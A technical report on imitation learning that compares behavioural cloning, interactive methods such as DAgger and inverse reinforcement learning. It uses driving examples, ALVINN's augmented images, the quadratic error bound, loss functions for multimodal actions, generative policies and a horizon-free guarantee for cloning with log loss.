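# Learning a policy directly from demonstrations, compared with behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

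## What it means to learn a policy from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use an expert's behaviour to train a system to act. The system may be a robot arm, a program that plays a video game or the controller of a car. The expert is usually a person, but it can also be a planning program that is too slow to run on the machine itself. People use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to demonstrate than to program or define with a scoring rule. Much of the field developed in robotics, where it is also called learning from demonstration, programming by demonstration or apprenticeship learning.

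Most methods for learning from demonstrations follow one of three approaches. Behavioural cloning fits a policy that reproduces the expert's recorded actions. Interactive imitation learning lets the partly trained system act and has the expert supply the right action for the situations it encounters. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind the expert's behaviour, then computes a policy that serves that objective. All three address the same problem, and stating it precisely makes their differences easier to see.

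### The problem, with a car as the example

The classic case is ALVINN, a project of Dean Pomerleau's at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau drove the vehicle, collected pairs of coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a neural network to predict the angle for a new image (Bagnell, 2015). The network was tiny by present standards, with 30 by 32 input units, one hidden layer of five units and 30 output units (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). The training data covered about five minutes of driving per type of road, according to Barnes's university lecture slides, *Introduction to Imitation Learning*.

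A drive is a sequence of T decisions, and T is called the *horizon*. At each step the car is in some *state* s, which includes its place in the lane, its heading, its speed and the road ahead. The controller picks an *action* a, here a steering angle, and the *dynamics* of the world then produce the next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after action a in state s. Strictly, a state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so a single camera image is not a state because it does not show speed. Much of the literature still writes s for whatever input the controller receives, which is harmless unless the expert can see something that the learner cannot.

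A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. No learner can represent every rule. A network with five hidden units, for example, can express only some of the maps from images to steering angles. Π stands for the set of policies the learner can represent, and π* for the expert's policy. *Realizability* is the assumption that Π contains π*. The asterisk here means "expert", although in much of the reinforcement learning literature it means "optimal". An expert in imitation learning need not be optimal, and human drivers, for example, are not.

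The learner has only samples of π*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates this with road traffic, where nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every situation, but datasets such as NGSIM contain the paths that real cars took. A *demonstration* is one such recording, a sequence of states together with the expert's action in each. Some recordings lack the actions. When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, or a motion-capture rig records a human body, the data contain the limbs' movements but not the motor commands a robot would need to reproduce them, so the learner has to find the commands by other means.

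The imitator also receives no reward or penalty, unlike a system trained by ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal. This restriction would be odd for Go or Atari games, which come with a score, but driving has none. A good drive balances speed, comfort, legality and consideration for other road users, and there is no agreed formula for that balance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical reasons to be wary of writing a formula anyway: an optimiser may exploit a badly designed reward in ways its designer did not want, and trial and error on a physical robot can be expensive or dangerous. Demonstrations can be useful even where a score exists, because they reduce blind exploration. Osa and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the saving in samples is potentially exponential.

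### Cost, surrogate loss and the imitation gap

The learner cannot observe a cost, but to judge the result, theorists assume that some cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1 exists for taking action a in state s. They then ask what they can prove without knowing it. The notation below follows *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced the interactive algorithm DAgger.

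A policy does more than choose actions. Through the dynamics it also determines which states come up. Let d_π^t be the distribution of states at step t when π has been in control from the start, and let d_π be the average of these distributions over the T steps. For a car, d_π is a record of how often the policy has the vehicle centred in its lane, close to the kerb, halfway round a bend and so on. A cautious driver and a reckless one have different d_π on the same road. The total expected cost of a policy is then

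J(π) = T · E_{s∼d_π}[C_π(s)],

where C_π(s) is the expected cost of the action that π picks in s. Lower is better. The *imitation gap* is J(π) − J(π*), the learner's total expected cost minus the expert's. It can be negative, since a learner that smooths out an expert's lapses may drive better than the expert did.

Because the true cost C is hidden, training minimises a *surrogate loss* ℓ(s, π), which measures how far the learner's action in state s departs from the expert's. With a few discrete actions, this might be the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it matches, or a smoother upper bound on it. For a steering angle, the squared difference is a natural choice. In some problems the surrogate loss is the same as the true cost, as when the goal is to predict what the expert would do.

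How well the surrogate stands in for the cost depends on where one measures it. Suppose that ℓ is at least as large as C in every state. Then

J(π) ≤ T · E_{s∼d_π}[ℓ(s, π)],

simply by putting the larger quantity in place of the smaller. A low average loss *on the states that the learner itself visits* therefore guarantees a low total cost. A low average loss on some other collection of states gives no such guarantee without further argument.

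This supposition can fail, though. If a car slides into a ditch where both the expert and the learner would sit still, they agree perfectly from then on and the surrogate loss is zero, but the true cost of being in the ditch keeps growing. For costs of this kind, the guarantees also depend on the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

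### Two objectives

The choice of states on which to measure the loss yields two training problems that look almost identical on paper.

Behavioural cloning: choose π in Π to minimise E_{s∼d_π*}[ℓ(s, π)].

The general problem: choose π in Π to minimise E_{s∼d_π}[ℓ(s, π)].

The first averages over states the expert visits, while the second averages over states the learner visits. Ross and colleagues take the second as the goal of imitation learning and describe the first as the traditional approach, which ignores the change in distribution.

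Cloning is attractive because the expert's recordings are already samples from d_π*. The average loss over n recorded pairs, (1/n) Σ ℓ(s_i, π), therefore estimates the objective, and any standard classification or regression method can minimise it. The general problem has no ready-made dataset. Ross and colleagues assume that the dynamics are unknown and complex, so nobody can calculate d_π. The only way to learn about it is to put π in control and observe where the car goes.

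The difference between the two objectives vanishes when the expert is deterministic and the learner agrees with it in every state the expert reaches. The first state has the same distribution for both, and the learner's first action matches the expert's, so the second state also has the same distribution for both, and so on to step T. Hence d_π equals d_π*, and both objectives are zero. Realizability makes such a copy possible in principle, but a finite set of demonstrations will not normally identify it, and without realizability Π may contain no such copy. In practice the learner always makes some mistakes, so the two objectives differ.

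### Why the general problem is not ordinary supervised learning

Supervised learning fits a rule to labelled examples, and its theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This holds well enough for a program that sorts photographs, because labelling a cat as a dog does not change the next photograph. But a steering program that turns too far left changes its own next input, so the distribution of inputs it faces in use depends on the rule it has learned.

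A drive with only two decisions shows the consequences. The car starts in its lane, where the learner deviates from the expert's action with probability p. If it deviates, the car is on the verge for the second decision; otherwise the car stays in the lane. On the verge, the learner deviates from what the expert would do with probability q. A policy is then the pair (p, q), and its zero-one loss is p in the lane and q on the verge.

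The expert never leaves the lane, so the cloning objective is p. The number q does not appear in it. For the learner's own states, the car spends a share 1 − p/2 of its decisions in the lane and p/2 on the verge, which gives

(1 − p/2) · p + (p/2) · q = p − p²/2 + pq/2.

Suppose two learners both err in the lane 10% of the time, but one handles the verge perfectly (q = 0) and the other always gets it wrong (q = 1). Cloning gives both the same error, 0.1 per decision, because it measures them only on the expert's states. On the states they reach themselves, the first averages 0.095 mistakes per decision and the second 0.145, or 0.19 and 0.29 expected mistakes over the whole drive. More expert recordings would not reveal this difference, because the expert never enters the verge. Over longer drives, the extra mistakes can grow much faster than in proportion to T.

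The same formula shows the second difficulty, which is that the general objective may not be convex. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, and standard methods can find it reliably. Here the loss in each state is just p or q, so it is linear in the policy and therefore convex. The objective is not. When q = 0, it is 0 at p = 0 and 0.5 at p = 1, but halfway between it is 0.375, which is above the 0.25 on the straight line. This happens because the objective multiplies the loss in a state by the frequency of that state, and both depend on the policy. Ross and colleagues state the general fact that the objective can be non-convex even when the loss in every state is convex in the policy.

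A related problem arises in gradient descent, which trains a policy by small steps that lower the objective. A small change in the policy changes both the loss in each state and how often each state occurs. Supervised learning computes only the first effect. The second depends on the unknown dynamics, so the trainer can estimate it only from rollouts, meaning runs of the policy in the environment. Interactive methods such as DAgger avoid differentiating through the dynamics. They roll out the current policy to collect states, have the expert label them, train on those fixed states by supervised learning, and repeat.

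Osa and colleagues list other ways in which imitation differs from textbook supervised learning. The output often has to respect physical limits or form a coherent plan. Demonstrations are expensive to collect, and the expert and the learner may have different bodies, so that a movement natural for a person is impossible for the robot copying it. These are serious engineering problems, but they affect all three approaches, which differ mainly in how they deal with the data's dependence on the policy.

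### What "direct" means

Papers use "direct" in conflicting ways, which can mislead anyone comparing "direct policy learning" with behavioural cloning.

In the broad usage, a method is direct if it outputs a policy rather than a reward function. Osa and colleagues divide the whole field this way, into methods that directly replicate the desired behaviour and methods that learn its hidden objective. Behavioural cloning is the standard direct method in this sense, and their survey includes DAgger in its chapter on cloning, as one form of interaction between teacher and student. Gammelli and colleagues still follow this usage in a textbook draft of October 2026, which presents DAgger as a remedy within behavioural cloning. According to lecture slides from TU Berlin, Schaal, Ijspeert and Billard were already using "direct policy learning" for cloning itself in a 2003 review.

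The narrow usage comes from Yue and Le's *Imitation Learning*, a tutorial at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "direct policy learning" only for learning with an interactive demonstrator, an expert who remains available while the learner trains. Cloning is then the one-step special case, which collects data from the expert, fits a policy, and stops. The full method then runs the fitted policy, collects the expert's response to what happened, and fits again. Barnes borrows the tutorial's classification of methods but calls both cloning and interactive learning "direct", so the term's meaning can differ even between closely related teaching materials.

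Some surveys divide the field in other ways. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) uses "policy derivation" to cover functions that map states to actions, as well as models of the dynamics and symbolic plans from which a policy follows. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) uses "direct policy learning" for interactive methods in which the teacher's feedback trains the choice of actions, and distinguishes these from interactive methods that learn desired state transitions or rewards. It counts grades and rankings of the robot's attempts as feedback, along with corrected actions.

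The title's contrast between learning a policy directly and behavioural cloning makes sense only in Yue and Le's narrow usage. In the broad usage, behavioural cloning is the best-known way of learning a policy directly. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report names methods by what happens during training instead of calling them "direct". *Behavioural cloning* means supervised learning of the expert's actions on the expert's own recorded states, with no further interaction. *Interactive imitation learning* means learning a policy from expert labels or corrections on states that the learner itself reaches, however textbooks classify it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward or cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, usually followed by planning or reinforcement learning with that function.

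### What each approach requires

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how the outputs of behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning differ, using a robot that must cross a city quickly and is given an expert's example routes. Cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies at junctions the expert never passed. A planner or reinforcement learning algorithm then has to turn that preference into actions. Most methods repeat this step many times, adjusting the reward, recomputing the policy and comparing the result with the demonstrations.

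The approaches also differ in what they require. Cloning needs only recorded demonstrations until the policy is deployed. An interactive method needs a simulator or a real car with a safety driver, so that a policy that is not yet good can be run, and an expert willing to label the resulting data. It can use earlier recordings but does not strictly depend on them. Inverse reinforcement learning can proceed without the expert once the demonstrations exist, but it needs either rollouts or a model of the dynamics to estimate how well a policy would do under a candidate reward.

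Some methods share features of more than one approach. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, then uses reinforcement learning to make the two harder to distinguish. It outputs a policy, as cloning does, but its other requirements match those of inverse reinforcement learning, so Barnes classes it as "indirect". The table adapts Barnes's classification of the three main approaches and adds a column for the planning step.

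| Approach | Output | Recorded demonstrations | Access to the environment during training | Expert who can be queried | Planning or reinforcement learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | Required | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Interactive imitation learning | Policy | Optional, useful as a start | Required, to run the learner's policy | Required | None in the basic form |
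| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward or cost function, and usually a policy computed from it | Required | Required, as rollouts or as a model of the dynamics | Not needed | Required to obtain a policy, often repeatedly |

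## Why a copied policy drifts into unfamiliar states

Because a policy's actions affect its later inputs, one small error can lead to larger ones. Suppose a cloned driver enters a bend and steers slightly less than the expert would. The car ends up 30 centimetres outside the expert's line, so the next camera image shows the kerb closer than in almost any recorded image. Training did little to constrain the policy's output for such an image, so an error is now more likely than it was in the middle of the lane, although the network may still extrapolate correctly. A second error puts the car further out, where there are even fewer recordings, and a few more put it on the roadside verge.

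Gammelli and colleagues call this *covariate shift*, and it affects more than cars. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand that closes slightly out of line with an object and then receives observations absent from the demonstrations. Skilled experts make the problem worse in one respect, because the less often their cars stray, the fewer examples the recordings contain of how to recover.

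Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a video-game car that steered by linear regression from a simplified screen image and left the track three or four times a lap on average. The usual causes of poor learning did not explain this, because a linear rule was adequate for the task, errors on held-out recordings were close to the training errors, and a very large training set did not fix the fault. The held-out recordings also came from the human's driving, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

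### ALVINN and the shifted images

Pomerleau recognised the danger of drift early. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version of the network, which learned from 1,200 simulated road images. The simulator varied the vehicle's position relative to the road centre and labelled each image with the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the centre a short distance ahead, so even this first training set contained examples of recovery. Pomerleau already planned to train the network on real images while a person drove, and warned that it would then need to see examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

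Generating the simulated images took about six hours of computer time, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate simulator, so Pomerleau switched to training the network live while a person drove. But a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data no longer included examples of steering back to it.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau addressed this problem by creating training images in which the vehicle was off course. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the vehicle appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. These views could be calculated geometrically because the camera's position relative to the ground was known. The driver's steering direction was wrong for the new views, so a simple steering model replaced it with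 the direction that would remove the added displacement and bring the vehicle to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* used only sideways shifts, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. In both versions, the 15 images replaced 15 older ones in a store of 200, the network trained once on the whole store, and the cycle repeated with a new camera image. The store kept the network from forgetting how to take bends while it trained on a long straight stretch. After about 50 cycles, with a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network had seen roughly 50 real views and 700 altered ones. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

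Neither paper compares this network with one trained without the altered images, so it is unknown how much those images contributed. The method also requires knowing the correct action in each invented situation. A simple formula can provide that action in place of the expert when a car is slightly out of line on a flat road, but there may be no comparable formula for a robot hand that has knocked over a cup.

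Altered images also do not help with other kinds of distribution shift. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, ALVINN learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When Pomerleau tested it in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left and the vehicle swerved from side to side. The unfamiliar images came from a change in the test conditions, whereas those in the drifting car come from the policy's own errors and can occur even on the road where the expert made the recordings.

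### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage such errors can do. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, suppose that a policy π has expected loss ε on the expert's states, where the loss is the zero-one loss or an upper bound on it. Then, for any task cost between 0 and 1 per step,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Around the same time, Syed and Schapire gave a short proof of an almost identical result in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Their proof sorts whole runs into two groups. The version here assumes both policies are deterministic.

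1. Let ε_t be the probability, when the expert is in control, that step t brings a state in which the learner would choose a different action. The average of ε_t over the T steps is at most ε, so the sum is at most Tε.
2. Call a run *matched* if the learner would choose the expert's action in every state along it. An unmatched run contains at least one disagreement. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the expert produces an unmatched run with probability at most Tε.
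3. Each matched run is equally likely under the two policies, because the starting state, the actions and the dynamics are the same. Matched runs therefore contribute equally to J(π) and J(π*), and the learner too produces an unmatched run with probability at most Tε.
4. The whole imitation gap comes from unmatched runs. In such a run the learner pays at most T and the expert at least 0. The gap is therefore at most Tε · T = T²ε.

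One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. The proof assumes the maximum loss of T after the first mistake, whatever the learner does next. The bound therefore covers both a car that drifts off the road through a series of growing errors and one that ends up in a ditch after a single wrong turn.

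### Leaving the road, in numbers

Suppose the expert never leaves the road and has zero loss. The learner errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the road. One error takes the car off the road permanently, and the loss is 1 for that step and every step after it.

The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since the learner must first get through t − 1 steps without one. The car then pays for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is the sum of these products over all t, which Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use to explain the quadratic rate informally. It simplifies to

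J(π) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

For T = 100, the probability of an error-free drive is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, and the expected cost is 100 − 999 × 0.0952, or about 4.9. For T = 1,000, the probability falls to 0.368 and the expected cost is 1,000 − 999 × 0.6323, or about 368.

If everything else stays the same but the car is back on the road one step after an error, the wrong action still incurs a loss of 1. Every step then has an expected loss of ε, and the total over T steps is Tε.

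| Horizon T | Probability of at least one error before the end | Expected cost if the car never returns | Upper limit: the smaller of T and T²ε | Expected cost if each error is undone at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 9,001 | 10,000 | 10 |

Lengthening the drive from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the cost of unrecoverable errors by about 75 and that of recoverable errors by 10. While Tε is small, the unrecoverable cost is close to T²ε/2, half the bound, because the first error falls on average about halfway through the drive. Growth slows once most drives contain an error, since a drive's cost cannot exceed T. The bound reaches this maximum when T is 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, and is uninformative from that length on.

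The difference affects how accurate the policy must be. To guarantee an expected extra cost of at most 1 over 1,000 steps, the quadratic bound requires an error rate of one in a million. If the policy corrects every error immediately, one in a thousand is enough. Many real tasks lie between these extremes. For example, if the car needed 20 costly steps to recover from each error, an error rate of one in a thousand would give an expected extra cost of at most 20 over 1,000 steps.

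### Can the worst case occur?

The factor of two between the example and the bound disappears if all the risk falls on the first decision. An average error rate of ε then allows an error probability of Tε at that decision, and an error there can spoil all T steps. This arrangement gives a total cost of

J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε,

which is the cost in an example by Ross and Bagnell that Ross and colleagues cite to show that the bound is tight. When the expert's cost is zero, the gap is exactly T²ε.

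Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth in sequence prediction in 2006. In that setting a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes in Kääriäinen's example as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

Predicting a sequence of alternating zeros and ones reproduces this formula. The program should output the opposite of its input, which is its own previous output, but fails with probability ε. After one failure, its outputs stay wrong until a second failure corrects them. The probability of being wrong at step t is therefore (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which is close to tε when tε is small. The expected total over T steps is then roughly T²ε/2 mistakes. With ε = 0.001, the exact sum is about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. The program fails no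 more often per step than it did in training, but each failure corrupts a long stretch of output.

These examples show that a policy with error rate ε *can* be this bad, but not whether cloning would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning reaches a gap of exactly zero from a single expert demonstration. They therefore asked how well any learning method can do with N expert runs in a task with |S| states. For every method, there is some task on which the expected gap is at least of the order of |S|T²/N. Cloning a deterministic expert achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert during its N runs.

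The hard tasks in this proof contain states that none of the N runs reached. The learner has no information about the right action in those states, or about where any action leads, and a wrong guess hurts performance for the rest of the run. This is a much stronger reason to take the quadratic rate seriously than a hand-picked bad policy, though it still concerns the worst-case task.

### Conditions on the bound

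The gap between learner and expert grows quadratically only if the effects of mistakes last for a large part of the remaining run. This can happen because nobody could recover from the mistake, as when a car is stuck in a ditch, or because the learner doesn't know how to. A car on the verge, for example, may need only a small turn of the wheel, which the expert would make at once but the learner has never seen. Interactive training can help in the second case, since the gap grows only in proportion to T if the learner has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss.

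A cloned policy sometimes recovers without such training. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports a cloned driver in the CARLA driving simulator that returned to its lane from deviations far larger than any in its training data. The training drives had started at most 0.25 metres and 3 degrees out of line, and the developers checked that their later recordings of recoveries were not in the training set. The observation is qualitative, and the mechanism is unexplained. The paper proposes testing recovery by starting the car at a range of offsets and counting how often it is back in position within five seconds without a collision. The observation shows that drift is not inevitable, but that test is still needed to measure how often a cloned driver can recover from it.

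The comparison across horizons also holds ε fixed as T grows. This is reasonable when the same policy drives for longer with the same error rate, but less so when longer tasks also come with longer demonstrations, which contain more labelled decisions and may lower ε. In later analyses where ε depends on T, the quadratic penalty disappears under some conditions.

Bagnell recommends reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can go on having effects, rather than as the literal number of decisions. A similar idea applies to tasks with no fixed end, where theorists often give each step γ times the weight of the one before, for a discount factor γ below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that the worst-case gap for cloning is quadratic in this horizon too.

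The bound is weaker for experts who vary their actions. If the learner is deterministic and has probability ε of missing the expert's action, Syed and Schapire guarantee a gap of at most 2T²√ε. At ε = 0.001, this is about 63 times as large as T²ε. A high error rate can be harmless, though, because an expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions will disagree with any deterministic learner at least half the time, even if the learner's choices are just as good. For near-optimal experts, Syed and Schapire prove a bound of 4T³ε plus the expert's own shortfall from the optimum. This bound is linear in ε, but the extra factor of T makes it useful only when ε is very small.

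The theorem also relies on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy that outputs a steering angle as a real number will almost never do so. Its zero-one loss is then close to 1 even if its squared error is tiny, and T²ε exceeds the maximum possible cost. Continuous actions therefore need a separate analysis, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T in that setting.

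## The case for behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning remains the usual way to learn from demonstrations despite the quadratic bound. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes today's general-purpose robot policies as behavioural cloning with more human demonstrations and more expressive models.

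Behavioural cloning is appealing partly because it needs only recordings. The unfinished policy controls nothing during training, so it cannot cause an accident. Interactive methods give up some of this protection. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that DAgger requires experts to provide labels while they are not fully in control of the system, which raises safety concerns and probably worsens the labels too, because the experts lose direct feedback on their actions. Cloning also loses its protection once someone runs the policy to test it, and such tests are hard to avoid because the error measured on held-out recordings can fail to reveal serious faults.

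Cloning is also ordinary supervised learning, so developers can reuse existing architectures, optimisers and pretrained networks. The π0 family of robot models, for example, combines a network pretrained on images and text with a smaller one that generates motor commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the top two entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, built on the family's π0.5 model. The 2026 entry described in the paper also built on π0.5, but used an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some tasks that the cloned policy could not.

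Language models are the largest application of behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics append it to the text. Pre-training on a large corpus and supervised fine-tuning on example answers are both behavioural cloning, because they train the model to predict the next token in existing text.

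### Maximum likelihood and the choice of loss

Modern cloning usually chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Given N demonstrations of T steps each, the objective is:

choose π in Π to minimise Σ_i Σ_t log(1/π(a_t^i | s_t^i)),

where s_t^i and a_t^i are the state and action at step t of demonstration i. This is the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss. With natural logarithms, a recorded action costs nothing if the policy gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the policy gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the policy gave it probability 0.01.

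The zero-one loss and the squared loss lead to different behaviour. Suppose a branch lies across the middle of the road. In the recordings, 60% of drivers steer 10 degrees left and the other 40% steer 10 degrees right.

| Loss | What minimises it | Result at the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | The most frequent action | Always 10 degrees left |
| Squared | The average action | Always 2 degrees left, into the branch |
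| Logarithmic | The expert's own probabilities | 10 degrees left 60% of the time, 10 degrees right 40% of the time |

Under the squared loss, steering 10 degrees left has an expected error of 0.4 × 20² = 160, because it is 20 degrees away from what 40% of the drivers did. Steering 2 degrees left has an expected error of 0.6 × 8² + 0.4 × 12² = 96. Steering 2 degrees left causes a crash, yet it has a lower expected error than either valid manoeuvre, and more data would only make the learner converge more closely on it.

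The zero-one loss avoids the crash, but it is hard to optimise because a small change to the network usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Log loss changes smoothly and penalises overconfidence. A policy that steered left with probability 0.99 would have an average log loss of about 1.85 at the branch, compared with 0.67 for one that matched the drivers' proportions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

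Log loss cannot prevent averaging if the policy cannot represent two separate choices. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on an angle x, the log loss for a recorded angle a is (a − x)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Minimising it therefore gives the same average as minimising the squared loss.

### Policies that can represent several valid actions

Generative policies solve this problem by representing a distribution over actions. An *autoregressive* policy divides actions into discrete tokens and predicts each token conditional on those before it. It can give high probability to left and right and almost none to the angles between them.

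*Diffusion* and *flow* policies keep the actions continuous. To train a flow policy, the trainer mixes a recorded action a with random noise z to get x = ta + (1 − t)z, where t is a random mixing proportion between 0 and 1, not a time step. The network receives x, t and the observation, and learns by squared loss to predict the direction a − z. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t reaches 1. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) uses nine steps.

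The network still averages, but separately at each intermediate point. A partly formed action to the left of centre probably came from a recording of a left turn, so the average direction there points left. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different manoeuvres. Diffusion policies also turn noise into an action in stages, by learning to remove the noise. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 robot tasks, and listed the ability to handle several valid actions among the approach's strengths.

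Averaging does cause failures in tasks designed to provoke it. Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with several valid routes, and a regression policy took the invalid average route and failed every time. It also scored zero with a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. Another policy learned only one grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. A controller therefore does not need to reproduce every way the expert does a task, as long as it follows one of them.

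The usual benchmarks show much less of this effect. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common simulated datasets average between about 1.0 and 1.2 distinct choices per situation. Pan and colleagues compared flow and regression policies with the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks and found similar results except on a few tasks that require high precision. In one test, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58% when both learned from human demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a policy that always acted the same way in the same situation, the figures were 72% and 64%. The gap narrowed from 20 points to 8, so variety in the human demonstrations can explain only part of it. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to computing an action in several supervised steps with noise added during training. A two-step regression policy designed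 on this principle performed about as well as the flow policies.

Their result suggests caution about a comparison in *Physical AI*, where a generative method succeeded 83.3% of the time on an insertion task and squared-error regression succeeded 6.7% of the time. The task had a tolerance of one millimetre, so precision may account for much of the difference.

Generative policies do not always preserve the available choices either. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds that these policies often settle on one kind of action per observation, and attributes this to datasets that record only one action at each decision point. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a different problem in city driving without a set route, where a basic diffusion policy could turn either left or right but was inconsistent. The method adds a regression objective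 during training and still uses the generative policy to drive.

### A guarantee without the quadratic penalty

These methods affect how well a policy fits the recordings, and the quadratic bound describes what happens when that fit is imperfect. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic penalty disappears under conditions that many applications at least roughly resemble.

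Let R be the range of the total cost, so that every run has a total cost between 0 and R. For a task with a single penalty for failure, R is 1. If each step can add a cost of up to 1, R can be as large as T.

The main idea is easiest to see with a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's.

1. For each policy in Π, let ρ be the probability that a run by the expert contains at least one state where that policy would choose a different action.
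2. The policy agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN).
3. If ρ is greater than log(|Π|/δ)/N, this probability is below δ/|Π|. The probability that *any* such policy agrees with every demonstration is therefore below δ.
4. The expert's policy is in Π, so at least one policy fits the demonstrations perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that does so has ρ of at most log(|Π|/δ)/N.
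5. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, only runs with a disagreement contribute to the gap, and here each adds at most R. The imitation gap is therefore at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The argument counts each demonstration as one piece of evidence, and T does not appear except through R and Π.

Log loss extends this result to policies that assign probabilities to actions. The probability of a complete run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the starting state and each transition. The starting state and transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the complete demonstrations most probable. Cloning with log loss is therefore *maximum likelihood estimation* of the expert's distribution over whole runs.

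Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where τ ranges over possible runs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no runs in common. If P_π is the distribution of runs under the learned policy π and P_π* is the expert's, standard theory gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P_π, P_π*) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

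For a deterministic expert they then prove that J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 4R · D²(P_π, P_π*). The gap is at most Rρ, and ρ is at most 4D². The crucial observation is that ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because runs without a disagreement are equally likely under both. The proof can therefore move from the expert's runs to the learner's without a penalty for distribution shift. Combining the two results gives

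J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

Because the distance is squared, halving the gap takes twice as many demonstrations. A bound based on the unsquared distance would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the gap would take four times as many.

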